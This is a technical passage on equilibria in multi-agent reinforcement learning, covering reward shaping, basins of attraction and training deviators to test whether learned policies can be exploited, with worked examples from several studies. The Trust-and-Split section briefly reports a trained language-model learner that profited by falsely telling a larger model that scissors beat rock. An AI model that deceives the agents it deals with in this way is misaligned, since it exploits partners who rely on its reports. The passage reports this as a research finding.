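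## Training experiments: which equilibrium is reached and whether it survives a deviator

An empirical game covers only the policies included in it. Repeated training runs show which equilibrium the learners tend to reach, and training a new agent against the finished policies may reveal a profitable deviation that was missing from the game's payoff table.

### Basins of attraction

When a game has several equilibria, the outcome often depends on where learning starts. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning reaches it.

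In the stag hunt used so far, players who hunt the stag together earn 4 each, a player who hunts a hare earns 3, and a player who hunts the stag alone earns 1. Suppose a share $x$ of a large population hunts the stag, and players tend to switch to whichever choice earns more. Hunting the stag then earns $1+3x$ on average and hunting a hare earns 3, so stag hunting spreads if $x$ starts above 2/3 and dies out if it starts below. If every starting share is equally likely, a third of runs end with everyone hunting the stag.

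A shaped reward can move this boundary without removing either pure equilibrium. With a bonus of $b$ for hunting the stag together, the boundary is at

$$x=\frac{2}{3+b},$$

which is 1/2 for $b=1$ and 1/3 for $b=3$. Hunting hares remains an equilibrium however large the bonus is, because a lone stag hunter never receives it.

### Good and bad potentials

Devlin and Kudenko tested this effect in 2011 with the coordination game described earlier, in which agents earn 9 for taking a safe route, or enter a risky state where they earn 10 for matching actions and $-10$ for different ones. One potential was 5 at the start, 10 in the risky state and 15 after a match. The other was the same, except that the 15 came after a mismatch. They ran each version 100 times, with 100,000 episodes per run.

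The agents learned to match 72% of the time without shaping, 100% of the time with the good potential, and never with the bad one. The bad potential was meant to encourage mismatches, but a mismatch is not an equilibrium, so the agents learned to take the safe route instead.

The badly shaped agents also settled after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for unshaped agents. A designer who measured only the time to a stable policy would have preferred the bad potential to no shaping. The returns would have been only a weak sign of the problem, because the safe route earns 9 and a match earns 10.

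### A bonus for taking turns

The change in the basins in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* is large enough to work out by hand. Two households each choose whether to run an appliance at their preferred time or shift it to another time. The table gives the row household's cost, where $p$, between 0 and 1, is the inconvenience of shifting.

| | Other uses preferred time | Other moves |
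|---|---|---|
| **Use preferred time** | 1 | 0 |
| **Move** | $1+p$ | $2+p$ |

In a single round, both households use their preferred time. If the game continues with probability $\delta$ after each round, they can also take turns, which is an equilibrium when $p<\delta$. The analysis covers three policies. An insister always uses its preferred time. The other two copy the partner's last action, but one starts at its preferred time and the other starts by moving. When two copiers start differently, they alternate.

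One agent has to move first, which is risky. The averages here weight each round's cost by the probability that play reaches that round. With $p=0.5$ and $\delta=0.51$, a copier that moves first has an average cost of 0.993 per round if its partner is a copier that starts at its own preferred time, and 1.245 if its partner is an insister. If it insisted instead, its average cost would be 1 against either partner. Moving first therefore lowers its average cost by less than 0.01 against such a copier and raises it by 0.245 against an insister, so it is worthwhile only if more than 97% of partners are copiers of this kind. At $\delta=0.95$ the threshold drops to about 10%.

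The simulations match this calculation. In 1,000 runs of the replicator dynamics from random starting populations, most at $\delta=0.51$ ended without turn-taking, and a larger share reached it at $\delta=0.95$. With an added bonus for taking turns, agents reached turn-taking at both values of $\delta$, and the average cost fell by about 25%.

At $\delta=0.51$ the bonus was worth 49, while no cost in the game exceeds 2.5. It reduces the share of willing partners needed to escape the bad equilibrium from 97% to about 0.5%, but does not remove that equilibrium. An agent that moves first against an insister incurs a cost of 1.245 instead of 1 and gets no bonus, so two insisters remain in equilibrium. However, copiers that start at their preferred time do as well against insisters as insisters do, so random drift could easily supply the few willing partners needed.

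The team also trained reinforcement learners in a fuller simulation with two households and four appliances, where the bonus led agents to the better equilibrium more often. The paper doesn't report the number of runs or the frequencies, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Language models in the stag hunt

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* reports frequencies for a repeated stag hunt between two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. Each player earned 4 if both hunted stag and 1 if both hunted hare. If they chose differently, the hare hunter earned 3 and the stag hunter 0. With these payoffs, the boundary between the two equilibria's basins of attraction is at a 1/2 probability of hunting stag.

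When both models learned in the ordinary way, nine out of ten runs ended with both hunting hare. Agents earned a reward of about 1 in those runs and about 4 in the other, so the average of 1.30 doesn't represent any of the runs.

The team then replaced one model with a "shaper", which had the same payoffs but a longer horizon. The ordinary learner updated its policy after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes, using the total reward from all of them, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes. It could therefore learn how its behaviour affected what its partner learned. All five runs with a shaper ended with both models hunting stag, for an average reward of 3.96 each. If the shaper had made no difference, a split at least this extreme would occur in about one in 500 experiments.

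This intervention left the game's payoffs unchanged, so any improvement came from equilibrium selection. It required one agent to train differently from the others, which a designer may not be able to arrange in an open system.

Accidental features of the starting policies can matter just as much. In a control experiment with the game of chicken, one model received extra information about earlier rounds, and 80% of runs ended at the equilibrium that gave it the higher payoff. The team then changed the letters that named the partner's two actions. This left the payoffs unchanged but made the partner much more likely to go straight at the start of training, and all five runs ended at the opposite equilibrium. A designer who had tested only the first letters might have attributed the model's advantage to the extra information, when it came from the partner's starting policy.

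In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation normally earned each player 3, and a lone defector earned 4. When the study raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation to 6, all runs reached mutual cooperation. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs also gives it 6 for mutual cooperation, but this led to the one-sided cooperation described earlier, because a shaper with that reward has no reason to retaliate.

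### Poor learning in a game with one equilibrium

Agents can produce a bad outcome without having reached a bad equilibrium. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) simulates 22 drivers who choose every day between two routes. One is shorter, but its traffic has to give way where the routes meet. All the drivers first learn to take the shorter route. Ten of them then switch to autonomous vehicles that learn from scratch, while the other twelve keep their routes.

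The team checked all 1,024 combinations of routes for the ten vehicles. If each vehicle minimizes only its own travel time, the only equilibrium is for all of them to take the shorter route, which also gives the lowest total travel time. But vehicles trained on this objective with three standard algorithms did not reach this equilibrium. Their average travel times were between 62 and 66 seconds in the version with predictable traffic.

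The team added a reward for each vehicle's effect on the others. To calculate it, they simulated the same day again without that vehicle and compared everyone else's travel times. With this reward, the vehicles' own travel times fell to 57–59 seconds, and the human drivers' times fell from 64–70 seconds to about 51.

The team checked every combination again and found the same single equilibrium with weights of up to 100 on the new term. The main training runs used a weight of 200, above the range reported for this check. Even so, this design is more convincing than comparing travel times alone, because it suggests that the reward improved learning without changing the equilibrium.

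The general claim that the reward preserves equilibria is weaker. As with difference rewards, the subtracted travel times do not affect a vehicle's preferences, but the remaining travel times depend on its choice. Suppose a shortcut saves a vehicle 2 minutes and delays the others by 5 minutes in total. If the reward weights the others' time by $\beta$, the vehicle takes the shortcut only when $2>5\beta$, so a weight above 0.4 changes its choice. The proof by Psarou and colleagues rules this out by assuming either that a change that helps the vehicle also helps the others, or that the weight is small enough.

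The reward also compresses each effect with $\tanh$, which never exceeds 1, so a delay of 3 seconds counts almost as much as a delay of 60 seconds. A vehicle that delays three others by 3 seconds each therefore receives a larger penalty than one that delays one vehicle by 60 seconds.

A second experiment used the road network of Saint-Arnoult, with 111 drivers, ten of them in autonomous vehicles. The selfish equilibrium and the best outcome differ on this network, so the reward might have changed the equilibrium. When the reward covered the effect on all drivers, total travel time fell from 27,494 to 27,489 seconds, a 0.02% difference, smaller than the variation between runs. When the reward covered only the effect on other autonomous vehicles, total travel time rose by about a second.

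Psarou and colleagues did not check the equilibria of this larger network, which has far too many combinations to list. But they could easily have checked the combination the vehicles had learned. Ten vehicles with three routes each have only 20 possible deviations by a single vehicle, so in predictable traffic 20 more simulations would have been enough.

### Choosing a reward by the behaviour it trains

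Some methods search for a reward automatically. An outer process proposes a reward, an inner process trains agents on it, and the outer process adjusts the reward according to how well the agents do under the intended payoffs. This tests the reward together with the learning algorithm, but the chosen reward may work only from the starting points used in the search.

For example, suppose a designer looks for the smallest bonus that produces joint stag hunting in the game above, and every training run starts with agents that choose at random. The boundary is at 1/2 for a bonus of 1, so the search would pick a bonus just above 1, and every run would end with agents hunting the stag. But with a bonus of 1.1, agents that start by hunting the stag 40% of the time still end up hunting hares. A bonus of more than 2 for anyone who hunts the stag, alone or not, would make stag hunting dominant and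 remove the bad equilibrium. A search based only on trained behaviour would not favour this reward, and may reject it because its bonus is larger.

A reward chosen in this way may also stop working when the scale of the payoffs changes. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* tests this by comparing DRIVE with earlier methods in which agents reward one another. These include MATE, in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, and LIO, in which each agent learns how much to reward the others.

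In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets $-1$ if both cooperate and $-2$ if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets $-3$. If all payoffs are multiplied by $c$ and a MATE token is still worth 1, the agents face these rewards.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $-c+2$ | $-3c+1$ |
| **Defect** | $-1$ | $-2c$ |

Cooperation is dominant when $c$ is below 1. Between 1 and 3, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and above 3 defection is dominant. In one of the paper's tests, $c$ grows steadily from 1 to 5 during training, so mutual cooperation stops being an equilibrium halfway through. DRIVE avoids this problem because the payoffs it swaps grow along with the rest.

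The experiments covered the repeated prisoner's dilemma and three larger environments, with 20 runs for each method. When the payoffs stayed the same, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the larger environments. The team then varied the payoffs in four ways. MATE's cooperation declined in every case but one, and LIO maintained cooperation in only one environment. Three of the changes barely affected DRIVE. The fourth repeatedly brought all payoffs close to zero, and each time DRIVE's cooperation dipped and then recovered.

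These experiments measured cooperation among agents that all followed the exchange protocol. An agent that defects and skips the exchange keeps its payoff of 0, whereas cooperating would give it $-1$. The paper acknowledges that DRIVE relies on truthful communication but argues that refusing to respond is not rational. In a single round, however, the payoffs above make refusing rational for any owner who cares about the original rewards.

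### Training a deviator

A direct way to look for such weaknesses is to freeze all the trained policies except agent $i$'s and train a new policy $\hat\pi_i$ to replace it. The estimated gain is

$$\hat g_i=V_i^{\hat\pi_i,\pi_{-i}}-V_i^{\pi}.$$

The tester repeats this for every agent, or for every role if agents are interchangeable, and reports the largest gain. In two-player zero-sum games, researchers call this kind of estimate approximate exploitability.

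The deviator's gain is only a lower bound on the Nash gap, like a gap calculated from an empirical game, because a true best response earns at least as much as the policy the deviator learned. A gain of zero may simply mean that the deviator learned badly.

The deviator should maximise the shaped reward if a single owner will keep training all the agents on it. In an open system, it should maximise its own owner's real payoff, including any transfers the owner cannot avoid. In the energy game, the simulations found that the bonus produced turn-taking even when the game was unlikely to continue. At $\delta=0.2$ and $p=0.5$, the household that moves first pays 1.25 per round on average and would save 0.25 by insisting. But a deviator trained on the shaped reward would lose a bonus of 80 by insisting, so it would not learn to deviate.

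A tester can still add a potential-based term to help the deviator learn, since this leaves its best policy unchanged.

The frozen policies should also include any randomness the agents will have in use. In the coordination game from Devlin and Kudenko, the safe route is an equilibrium only if the second agent would be unpredictable in the risky state. If that agent would choose one action with probability $q$, the first agent can enter the risky state and choose the same action for an expected reward of $20q-10$, which is more than 9 when $q$ exceeds 0.95. Learners that explore at least 10% of the time keep $q$ at or below 0.95. If the tester switches exploration off when freezing them, the second agent always makes the same choice, and a deviator can gain 1.

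### Training budget and restarts

A deviator should get at least as much training as the original agents, and training should continue until its return stops rising. It may still be stuck at a local optimum, so some runs should start from the trained policy and others from a random policy or a simple hand-written exploiter, because each may lead to a different deviation.

Let $h$ be the chance that one run finds a profitable deviation. All $k$ independent runs miss it with probability $(1-h)^k$. To find it with at least 95% probability, a tester needs 5 runs if $h$ is 50%, 9 if it is 30%, and 29 if it is 10%. If eight runs find nothing, $h$ could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. If only three runs were done and found nothing, it could be as high as 63%.

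More restarts help if the deviator failed through bad luck, but not if every run misses the same strategy, as with the agents in Melting Pot that never discovered the long-term benefit of green mushrooms. A tester can check for this by running the same procedure against policies with a known weakness. If the deviator cannot exploit those, its failure to exploit the trained policies is only weak evidence that they are an equilibrium.

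The tester should also choose the best run on one set of episodes and measure its gain on another. Otherwise, the run that looks best may have been the luckiest, and the reported gain will be too high.

### Language models against greedy partners

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) applied such a test to language models. In its main game, Trust-and-Split, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. Each round, the players' private rock-paper-scissors hands determine which of them values a coin at 10 and which at 1. They exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their claims.

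If the player who values the coins more always takes all ten, each player averages 50 per round. If both always claim everything, each averages 27.5. The players see each other's hands and claims after every round, so they can punish dishonesty or greed later.

Models from several families, trained with standard reinforcement learning to maximise their own rewards, all ended up near the greedy payoff in all three games tested. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models had cooperated more before training. In Trust-and-Split, they learned to report their hands honestly and then claim all the coins.

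The team compared this with two alternatives. One trained the models on the sum of both players' rewards. The other, Advantage Alignment, left the rewards alone and changed the learning update. An ordinary update reinforces an action according to its advantage $A^1_t$, which is how much better than expected the action turned out for the agent. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k,$$

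where $A^2_t$ is the advantage for the partner and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. If recent rounds have gone well for the agent, the sum is positive and the update reinforces actions that help the partner. If they have gone badly, it reinforces actions that hurt the partner. The agent therefore learns to reciprocate. As the payoffs stay the same, so do the game's equilibria, and the method works by changing which one the agents reach.

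The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split, over eight training seeds.

| First player | Second player | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on the sum | Trained on the sum | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on the sum | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
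| Advantage Alignment | Trained on the sum | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Training on the sum gave the highest average return, very close to the maximum of 50. But when one of these agents met a greedy partner, its reward fell by 32.4, while the partner gained only 0.7 compared with cooperating. The partner could not have gained much more, because even a player who received every coin in every round would average 55. The Nash gap is therefore at most about 5, but the other player can lose many times that. The results of a deviation test should include the frozen agents' loss as well as the deviator's gain.

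A greedy player earned 30.0 against Advantage Alignment, slightly more than its partner's 26.2 but less than the 41.6 it would have earned by following the Advantage Alignment policy. Greed was therefore unprofitable, because a deviator's earnings should always be compared with what it would have earned by not deviating.

These greedy players had trained against each other, so they might have missed a better way to exploit a particular opponent. Piche and colleagues therefore trained new learners against frozen models. One opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort, and the learner began to profit at its expense after about 50 training steps. The learner sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. Against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, learners trained in the same way could not gain an advantage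 and learned to cooperate.

The first result makes the second more convincing, since it shows that this training procedure can find an exploit in Trust-and-Split when there is an easy one. But the second result comes from eight seeds of one algorithm, and the team does not claim a worst-case guarantee. A different learner might find a deviation that these runs missed.

Two of the eight Advantage Alignment seeds also became greedy, which the averages don't show. The average of 41.6 with a standard deviation of 8.5 is roughly consistent with six seeds earning about 46 and two staying at 27.5. A deviation test alone would not single out these two, because a policy that always claims everything is also hard to exploit. With the same settings on Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed output.

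### Partners that keep learning

A test with frozen partners is weak evidence about agents that continue to learn after deployment, because a deviator may be able to exploit the learning itself. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, two ordinary learners in the prisoner's dilemma ended at mutual defection and earned 1 each. If one of these policies were frozen, no deviator could earn more than 1 against it. But a shaper that played against an ordinary learner throughout its training earned 3.96 per round, close to the maximum of 4, and left its partner with 0.10. The shaper cooperated just often enough to keep its partner cooperating. This worked even against partners that initially cooperated only about a quarter of the time.

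The effect was equally strong in matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. At equilibrium, both players randomise evenly, and nobody can average more than 0 against an opponent who does so, but the shaper earned 0.99. When testing agents that keep learning, the tester should therefore let them learn during the test and train a deviator with a horizon that spans many of their updates.

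### Evidence from simulation and the field

All of these experiments were simulations, although some used real data. The energy study took preferred start times from records of Australian homes with solar panels, and prices from 396 days of bids in the Australian electricity market. The larger traffic experiment used a real road network. No household or driver used the trained agents, so the experiments cannot show whether owners would keep agents that sometimes accept a worse outcome for themselves to benefit others. In a field trial, the closest equivalent of a deviator is an owner who overrides the agent or switches it off. The trial would need to record how often this happens, how much the owner gains and how much everyone else loses.

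## A learned reward for a shared resource, tested by returns and by equilibria

Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Reward Functions for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained agents to share a resource and keep sharing it after a disruption. They evaluated the learned reward by returns and similar averages, so the study is a good case for examining what a test of equilibria would add.

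The main environment is a simplified version of Commons Harvest, the apple-picking game described earlier. Two agents move on an 8 by 8 grid around a single tree with 16 apples, and both see the whole grid. Under the usual reward, an agent gets 1 for each apple it eats.

### The resilience score

The score compares a disrupted episode with an undisturbed one on four indicators: the apples each agent has eaten, the apples still available, how equally the agents have eaten, and how long they wait between apples. Suppose a disruption occurs at time $t_d$, and an indicator is at its worst $\Delta t_f$ steps later and then has $\Delta t_r$ steps to recover. Its score is

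$$\rho_k=\frac{t_d+F_k\,\Delta t_f+G_k\,\Delta t_r}{t_d+\Delta t_f+\Delta t_r}.$$

$F_k$ is the indicator's total over the decline divided by its total over the same steps without a disruption, and $G_k$ is the same ratio for the recovery. This is the definition in Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*. (The formula printed in 2026 integrates the ratio over time without dividing by the duration, so an undisturbed group would not score 1 as intended.)

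For example, suppose a disruption at step 500 of 1,000 halves the number of apples for 100 steps, and the number then averages 80% of normal for the remaining 400. The score is $(500+50+320)/1000=0.87$. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the indicators' scores, which gives low values extra weight. Three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.5 have a harmonic mean of 0.75 and an ordinary average of 0.8.

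The score measures what a group loses through a disruption, so a group that harvests badly can still score 1 if the disruption makes it no worse. The 2024 method for several disruptions has another weakness. It combines successive scores $J_1$ and $J_2$ as

$$\frac{J_1+J_2}{2}\,(1+J_2-J_1),$$

to give credit for learning from the earlier disruption. A group that scores 0.8 both times gets 0.8 overall, while a group that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets 0.84, although it never did better. A designer should therefore not use resilience as the only measure of welfare.

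### Learning a reward from random play

The team recorded 500 episodes of 1,000 steps each, in which both agents moved at random and a disruption removed apples at step 500. They ranked the episodes by resilience and fitted a reward $\hat R(s)$ to the ranking.

They tried three forms of reward: a weighted sum of hand-written features, a weighted sum of the raw state variables, and a neural network. They also tried two losses, one of which was the logistic ranking loss described earlier. The other is a margin loss, which for a better trajectory $\tau$ and a worse one $\tau'$ is

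$$\max\big(0,\ \delta-[\hat R(\tau)-\hat R(\tau')]\big).$$

With $\delta=1$, a pair adds 0.6 to the loss if the better trajectory's learned return is higher by 0.4, and nothing if it is higher by at least 1. The margin $\delta$ was either 1 or the difference in resilience. The team chose pairs at random, from neighbours in the ranking, or by a mixture of the two. The margin loss therefore had six variants and the logistic loss had three. Combining these nine variants with three forms of reward gives 27 configurations.

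Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues eventually chose a reward that uses the margin loss and hand-written features of the state. They give available resources, fairness and the distance between agents as examples of suitable features. They say the chosen reward encourages agents to keep apart and to stay where apples are plentiful. They acknowledge that such features depend on expert knowledge, and that 500 trajectories were probably too few for the more general forms of reward.

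The reward also adds a constant $b$ at every step. If the ranked trajectories are equally long, $b$ adds the same amount to each, so its value cannot be inferred from the ranking. But $b$ can affect training, where an episode may end early because the agents have eaten everything. It then rewards agents for prolonging the episode if it is positive and for ending it sooner if it is negative.

### The hybrid reward and the selection rule

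The team trained agents on $\hat R$ alone and on a hybrid reward, which adds each agent's own apples:

$$r_i'(s,a)=r_i(s,a)+\lambda\hat R(s).$$

Here $r_i$ is the number of apples agent $i$ eats in that step, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the learned term, which is the same for both agents. Each training run used the PPO algorithm for 500 episodes.

Several rewards fitted with the logistic loss led to high resilience but made agents so cautious that they ate few apples. The team therefore chose the configuration using four criteria together: high resilience, high cumulative reward, few episodes in which agents ate the last apple, and little variation between episodes. This excludes rewards that lead agents to preserve apples but not eat them. But all four criteria describe agents that follow their trained policies, so a reward could satisfy them even if the resulting policies are easy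 to exploit.

### What the results establish

The main evaluation used longer episodes with three disruptions, two of them of a kind not seen in training. Some apples disappeared at step 1,250, regrowth slowed temporarily from step 2,500, and one agent moved at random from step 3,750 to step 3,900. This is a better test than repeating the training disruption.

Agents trained on the hybrid reward ate the last apple in 13.2% of 500 episodes. They ate more apples and kept the resource alive longer than random agents, agents rewarded for their own apples, and agents trained with QMIX, a method for cooperative teams. They were significantly more resilient than the random agents and the agents rewarded for their own apples, but not significantly more resilient than the QMIX agents.

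The team then repeated the procedure with four agents and three trees on a 16 by 16 grid, using 400 ranked trajectories and the configuration chosen in the smaller environment. They ran each method for 50 episodes of up to 2,000 steps.

| Training | Resilience | Apples eaten | Episode length | Last apple eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward | 0.889 ± 0.395 | 22.93 ± 4.77 | 1,923 ± 263 | 6 of 50 |
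| Own apples | 0.814 ± 0.469 | 16.74 ± 4.50 | 1,450 ± 625 | 25 of 50 |
| Random actions | 0.274 ± 0.293 | 14.51 ± 3.47 | 760 ± 361 | 50 of 50 |

The ± figures must be standard deviations, because a standard error of 625 steps is impossible for 50 episodes of this length. The hybrid reward was a large improvement over training agents on their own apples. It raised consumption by 6.2 apples (95% interval about 4.4 to 8.0) and cut the share of episodes in which agents ate the last apple by 38 percentage points (interval about 21 to 55).

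The difference in resilience is 0.075, with an interval from about −0.10 to 0.25, and Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues report that it is not significant. A study would need about 525 episodes per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. The evidence is therefore weakest for the measure the team used to rank the trajectories.

All these intervals describe variation between episodes played by the same trained agents. Another training run could produce agents that behave differently, and thousands of extra episodes with the original agents would not reveal this.

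### Would a selfish partner profit?

The comparison does not show whether an agent rewarded only for its own apples would benefit when paired with a partner trained on the hybrid reward. The agent that moved at random for 150 steps does not test this, because it was not trying to eat apples. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues came closer to testing it in 2024, when they added two scripted bots that overharvested. Resilience fell the longer the bots stayed, but this measured the harm to the group, not whether a bot ate more than it would have by showing restraint.

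A selfish partner would probably learn to exploit a harvester that leaves apples on the tree whatever the partner does. In a coin-collecting game, *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) paired a selfish learner with a partner whose policy was fixed. When the partner always cooperated, the learner came to exploit it.

However, the two-agent harvest may not be a social dilemma, because an agent that depletes the tree also loses its own future apples. Suppose leaving an apple leads to three more apples later, which the agents share equally. With two agents, each later gets 1.5 apples, so even a selfish agent does better by waiting. With four agents, each gets only 0.75, so a selfish agent eats the apple now. In the larger version of the game in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, selfish groups likewise destroyed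 the apples only when they had five or more members.

In that case, the agents trained on their own apples may have done badly because they had not learned enough. They trained for 500,000 steps, compared with 18 million at each stage of the larger study. The hybrid reward may have changed the equilibria, or it may have helped agents learn something that was already in their own interest.

### Why the potential-based theorem gives no assurance

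The potential-based theorem cannot settle this question. Potential-based rewards add up to the same amount whatever the agents do, but the hybrid reward adds $\lambda\hat R(s)$ at every step, so its total depends on which states the agents visit. For example, if a full tree adds 0.2 to an agent's reward at every step and $\gamma=0.99$, keeping the tree full forever adds $0.2/(1-0.99)=20$ to the return, as much as eating 20 apples immediately.

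This does not prove that the hybrid reward changed the equilibria. The converse theorem only guarantees that a reward of this kind changes them in at least one game, which may not be this one. The *ARMS* result about identical rankings does not apply either, because the team ranked trajectories by the group's resilience, not by each agent's own return.

A control experiment could help separate the two explanations. The designer uses the learned reward as a potential and trains agents on

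$$r_i(s,a)+\lambda\big(\gamma\hat R(s')-\hat R(s)\big),$$

with the potential set to 0 when an episode ends. This game has the same equilibria as the original one. If these agents also preserve the tree, the agents can learn restraint without any change to the equilibria. If they do not, the result is harder to interpret, because the potential may simply be a worse guide for learning.

### Two kinds of policy and a two-by-two table

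The missing test starts with two kinds of policy, trained with the same algorithm and budget. Hybrid policies come from pairs trained on the hybrid reward, and selfish policies come from pairs in which each agent is rewarded for its own apples.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) defines social dilemmas through a payoff table for a cooperating and a defecting policy. Because cooperation is a matter of degree, it classifies policies as one or the other by setting a threshold on some measure of behaviour. A designer could measure how often an agent eats an apple when only three remain. Without this measurement, a selfish agent that has learned restraint would count as a defector.

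The designer then simulates all four pairings under the same disruptions and records the states and the apples each agent eats. From these records, the designer can compute each agent's return under both the hybrid reward and a reward that counts only the apples it eats. The designer should try the selfish policy in both positions, because one hybrid agent roamed the grid while the other stayed near the right edge and harvested with little movement.

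With four agents, there are five possible mixes, from no hybrid policies to four. A Schelling diagram can replace the table, as in *SocialJax* (2025), a test suite for social dilemmas.

### A deviator trained against the hybrid policies

Next, the designer freezes one hybrid agent and trains a new partner to maximise the number of apples it collects. The existing selfish policies may be poor at exploiting restraint because they learned beside other selfish agents. The designer also trains a separate deviator on the hybrid reward to test whether the original pair had reached an equilibrium of the shaped game. If this deviator gains, the designer should train the hybrid agents for longer before considering a change to the reward.

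Scripted deviations take less compute, but they have to run against the trained agents. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), another test suite, includes an audit in which one agent halves its cooperation while the others keep theirs fixed. The audit gave the same result for every learning algorithm because it applies fixed actions to the environment instead of using the trained policies.

*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) uses both a trained deviator and a scripted one. In the main game, six agents repeatedly claim or leave one unit of a resource. A lone claimer gets the whole unit, while several claimers lose a fraction $c$ of it and split the rest. If nobody claims the unit, it goes to the agent that has received least. Agents trained to maximise a common measure of fair welfare wasted nothing among themselves, but a lone trained defector took everything.

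Savcı then trained a more robust team against a growing collection of defectors. At $c=0.9$, a newly trained defector got 1.20 times its fair share of the resource that the agents received, and a scripted agent that always claimed got 3.93 times. A larger share is not necessarily profitable, although Savcı treats it as the worse result.

Over 100 steps, an agent that takes turns gets about 16.7 units. The trained defector got about 19, mostly by waiting until the end of the episode, when the others had little time to respond. The script led the others to contest its claims, which destroyed most of the resource. Even with an average share in every team, the script would have received only about 9 to 14 units. A selfish owner would therefore prefer the trained defector, although the script does more damage. The apple test should report the deviator's gain and its partner's loss separately,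 both in apples.

### How many seeds and episodes

Suppose the designer wants to detect a difference of $d$ apples per episode between deviating and not deviating. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, each policy needs about

$$m=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

episodes, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of an agent's apples. With the spread of 4.77 from the four-agent results, this gives 90 episodes for a difference of 2 apples and about 360 for a difference of 1. That spread describes the group, so a single agent's apples may vary more or less. A short pilot with the real pairings would give a better figure, and if $\sigma$ turned out to be twice as large, the designer would need four times as many episodes.

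This calculation covers only one pair of trained agents, so the designer also needs several training runs to learn about the reward. Suppose, for illustration, that the true gain from deviating varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 apples. With ten runs and 90 episodes per policy in each, the 95% interval for the average gain is about ±1.5 apples. Ten times as many episodes per policy would narrow it only to about ±1.4, while twenty runs with the original 90 episodes per policy would narrow it to about ±1.0.

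### Good returns with a bad equilibrium

The payoffs in the next two tables are invented, except for 23 and 17, which are the rounded four-agent averages. Each cell gives the row agent's apples per episode, with its hybrid reward in brackets. The learned term adds 12 for each agent if both use the hybrid policy, 4 if only one does and 0 if neither does.

| | Partner hybrid | Partner selfish |
|---|---|---|
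| **Hybrid** | 23 (35) | 12 (16) |
| **Selfish** | 30 (34) | 17 (17) |

Two hybrid agents eat 23 apples each and two selfish agents eat 17 each, so a comparison of average returns favors the hybrid policy. But whichever policy its partner uses, an agent eats more apples with the selfish policy. If each agent's payoff is the number of apples it eats, the only equilibrium is therefore for both to be selfish, which lowers the total from 46 to 34.

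The hybrid reward has two equilibria in pure policies, one where both agents use the hybrid policy and one where both use the selfish policy. An agent that switches alone would get 34 instead of 35 in the first and 16 instead of 17 in the second. An agent prefers the hybrid policy only if its partner uses it more than half the time.

If one owner controls both agents, the remedy is to increase $\lambda$. If the designer multiplies $\lambda$ by $k$, the hybrid policy does better than the selfish one against a hybrid partner when $23+12k>30+4k$, or $k>0.875$, and against a selfish partner when $12+4k>17$, or $k>1.25$. Increasing $\lambda$ by more than 25% therefore removes the bad equilibrium from the payoff table. The agents will learn new policies with the larger $\lambda$, so the designer has to run the test again.

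In an open system, a larger $\lambda$ does not help, because owners count only apples. Enforced reward exchange would help if each agent gave away more than about 39% of its apples, because the hybrid policy would then be better against either partner.

Another option is to train the hybrid agents to respond when their partner overharvests. In the 2017 coin experiment, a selfish learner learned to cooperate when its partner rewarded cooperation and punished defection. If such a response reduced the selfish agent's harvest from 30 apples to below 23, the agent would no longer gain by exploiting a hybrid partner.

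### Good returns with a good equilibrium

In the following table, only the payoffs for mixed pairs are different.

| | Partner hybrid | Partner selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Hybrid** | 23 (35) | 18 (22) |
| **Selfish** | 21 (25) | 17 (17) |

The averages for matching pairs are still 23 and 17, so the usual comparison would give the same result. But the hybrid policy now earns more apples and more hybrid reward against either partner. The only equilibrium in the table is for both agents to use the hybrid policy, so the designer can keep the reward for now.

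The selfish agents were not at an equilibrium, because either could have gained an apple by switching to the hybrid policy. Training that rewarded each agent for its own apples had stopped at a poor outcome, and the hybrid reward helped the agents learn a better one. The designer could therefore try the potential-based version, which would also keep the original equilibria in larger environments.

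The designer should still test trained deviators here. If the best one eats 22 apples beside a hybrid partner, training has found nothing better than restraint, which yields 23. If it eats 26, the designer should add it to the table and consider the remedies for the exploitable case. The designer should also repeat the test before adding agents, because with more agents, each bears a smaller share of the loss from depleting the tree.

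### What the test would cost

The two-by-two table needs 10 million steps of training, with ten runs for each kind of policy at the original training budget. Playing 90 episodes of 5,000 steps for each of the four pairings in every run adds 18 million. Training deviators for both positions from three starting policies takes 60 runs for each reward. At a million steps per run, twice the original budget, the two rewards together need 120 million steps.

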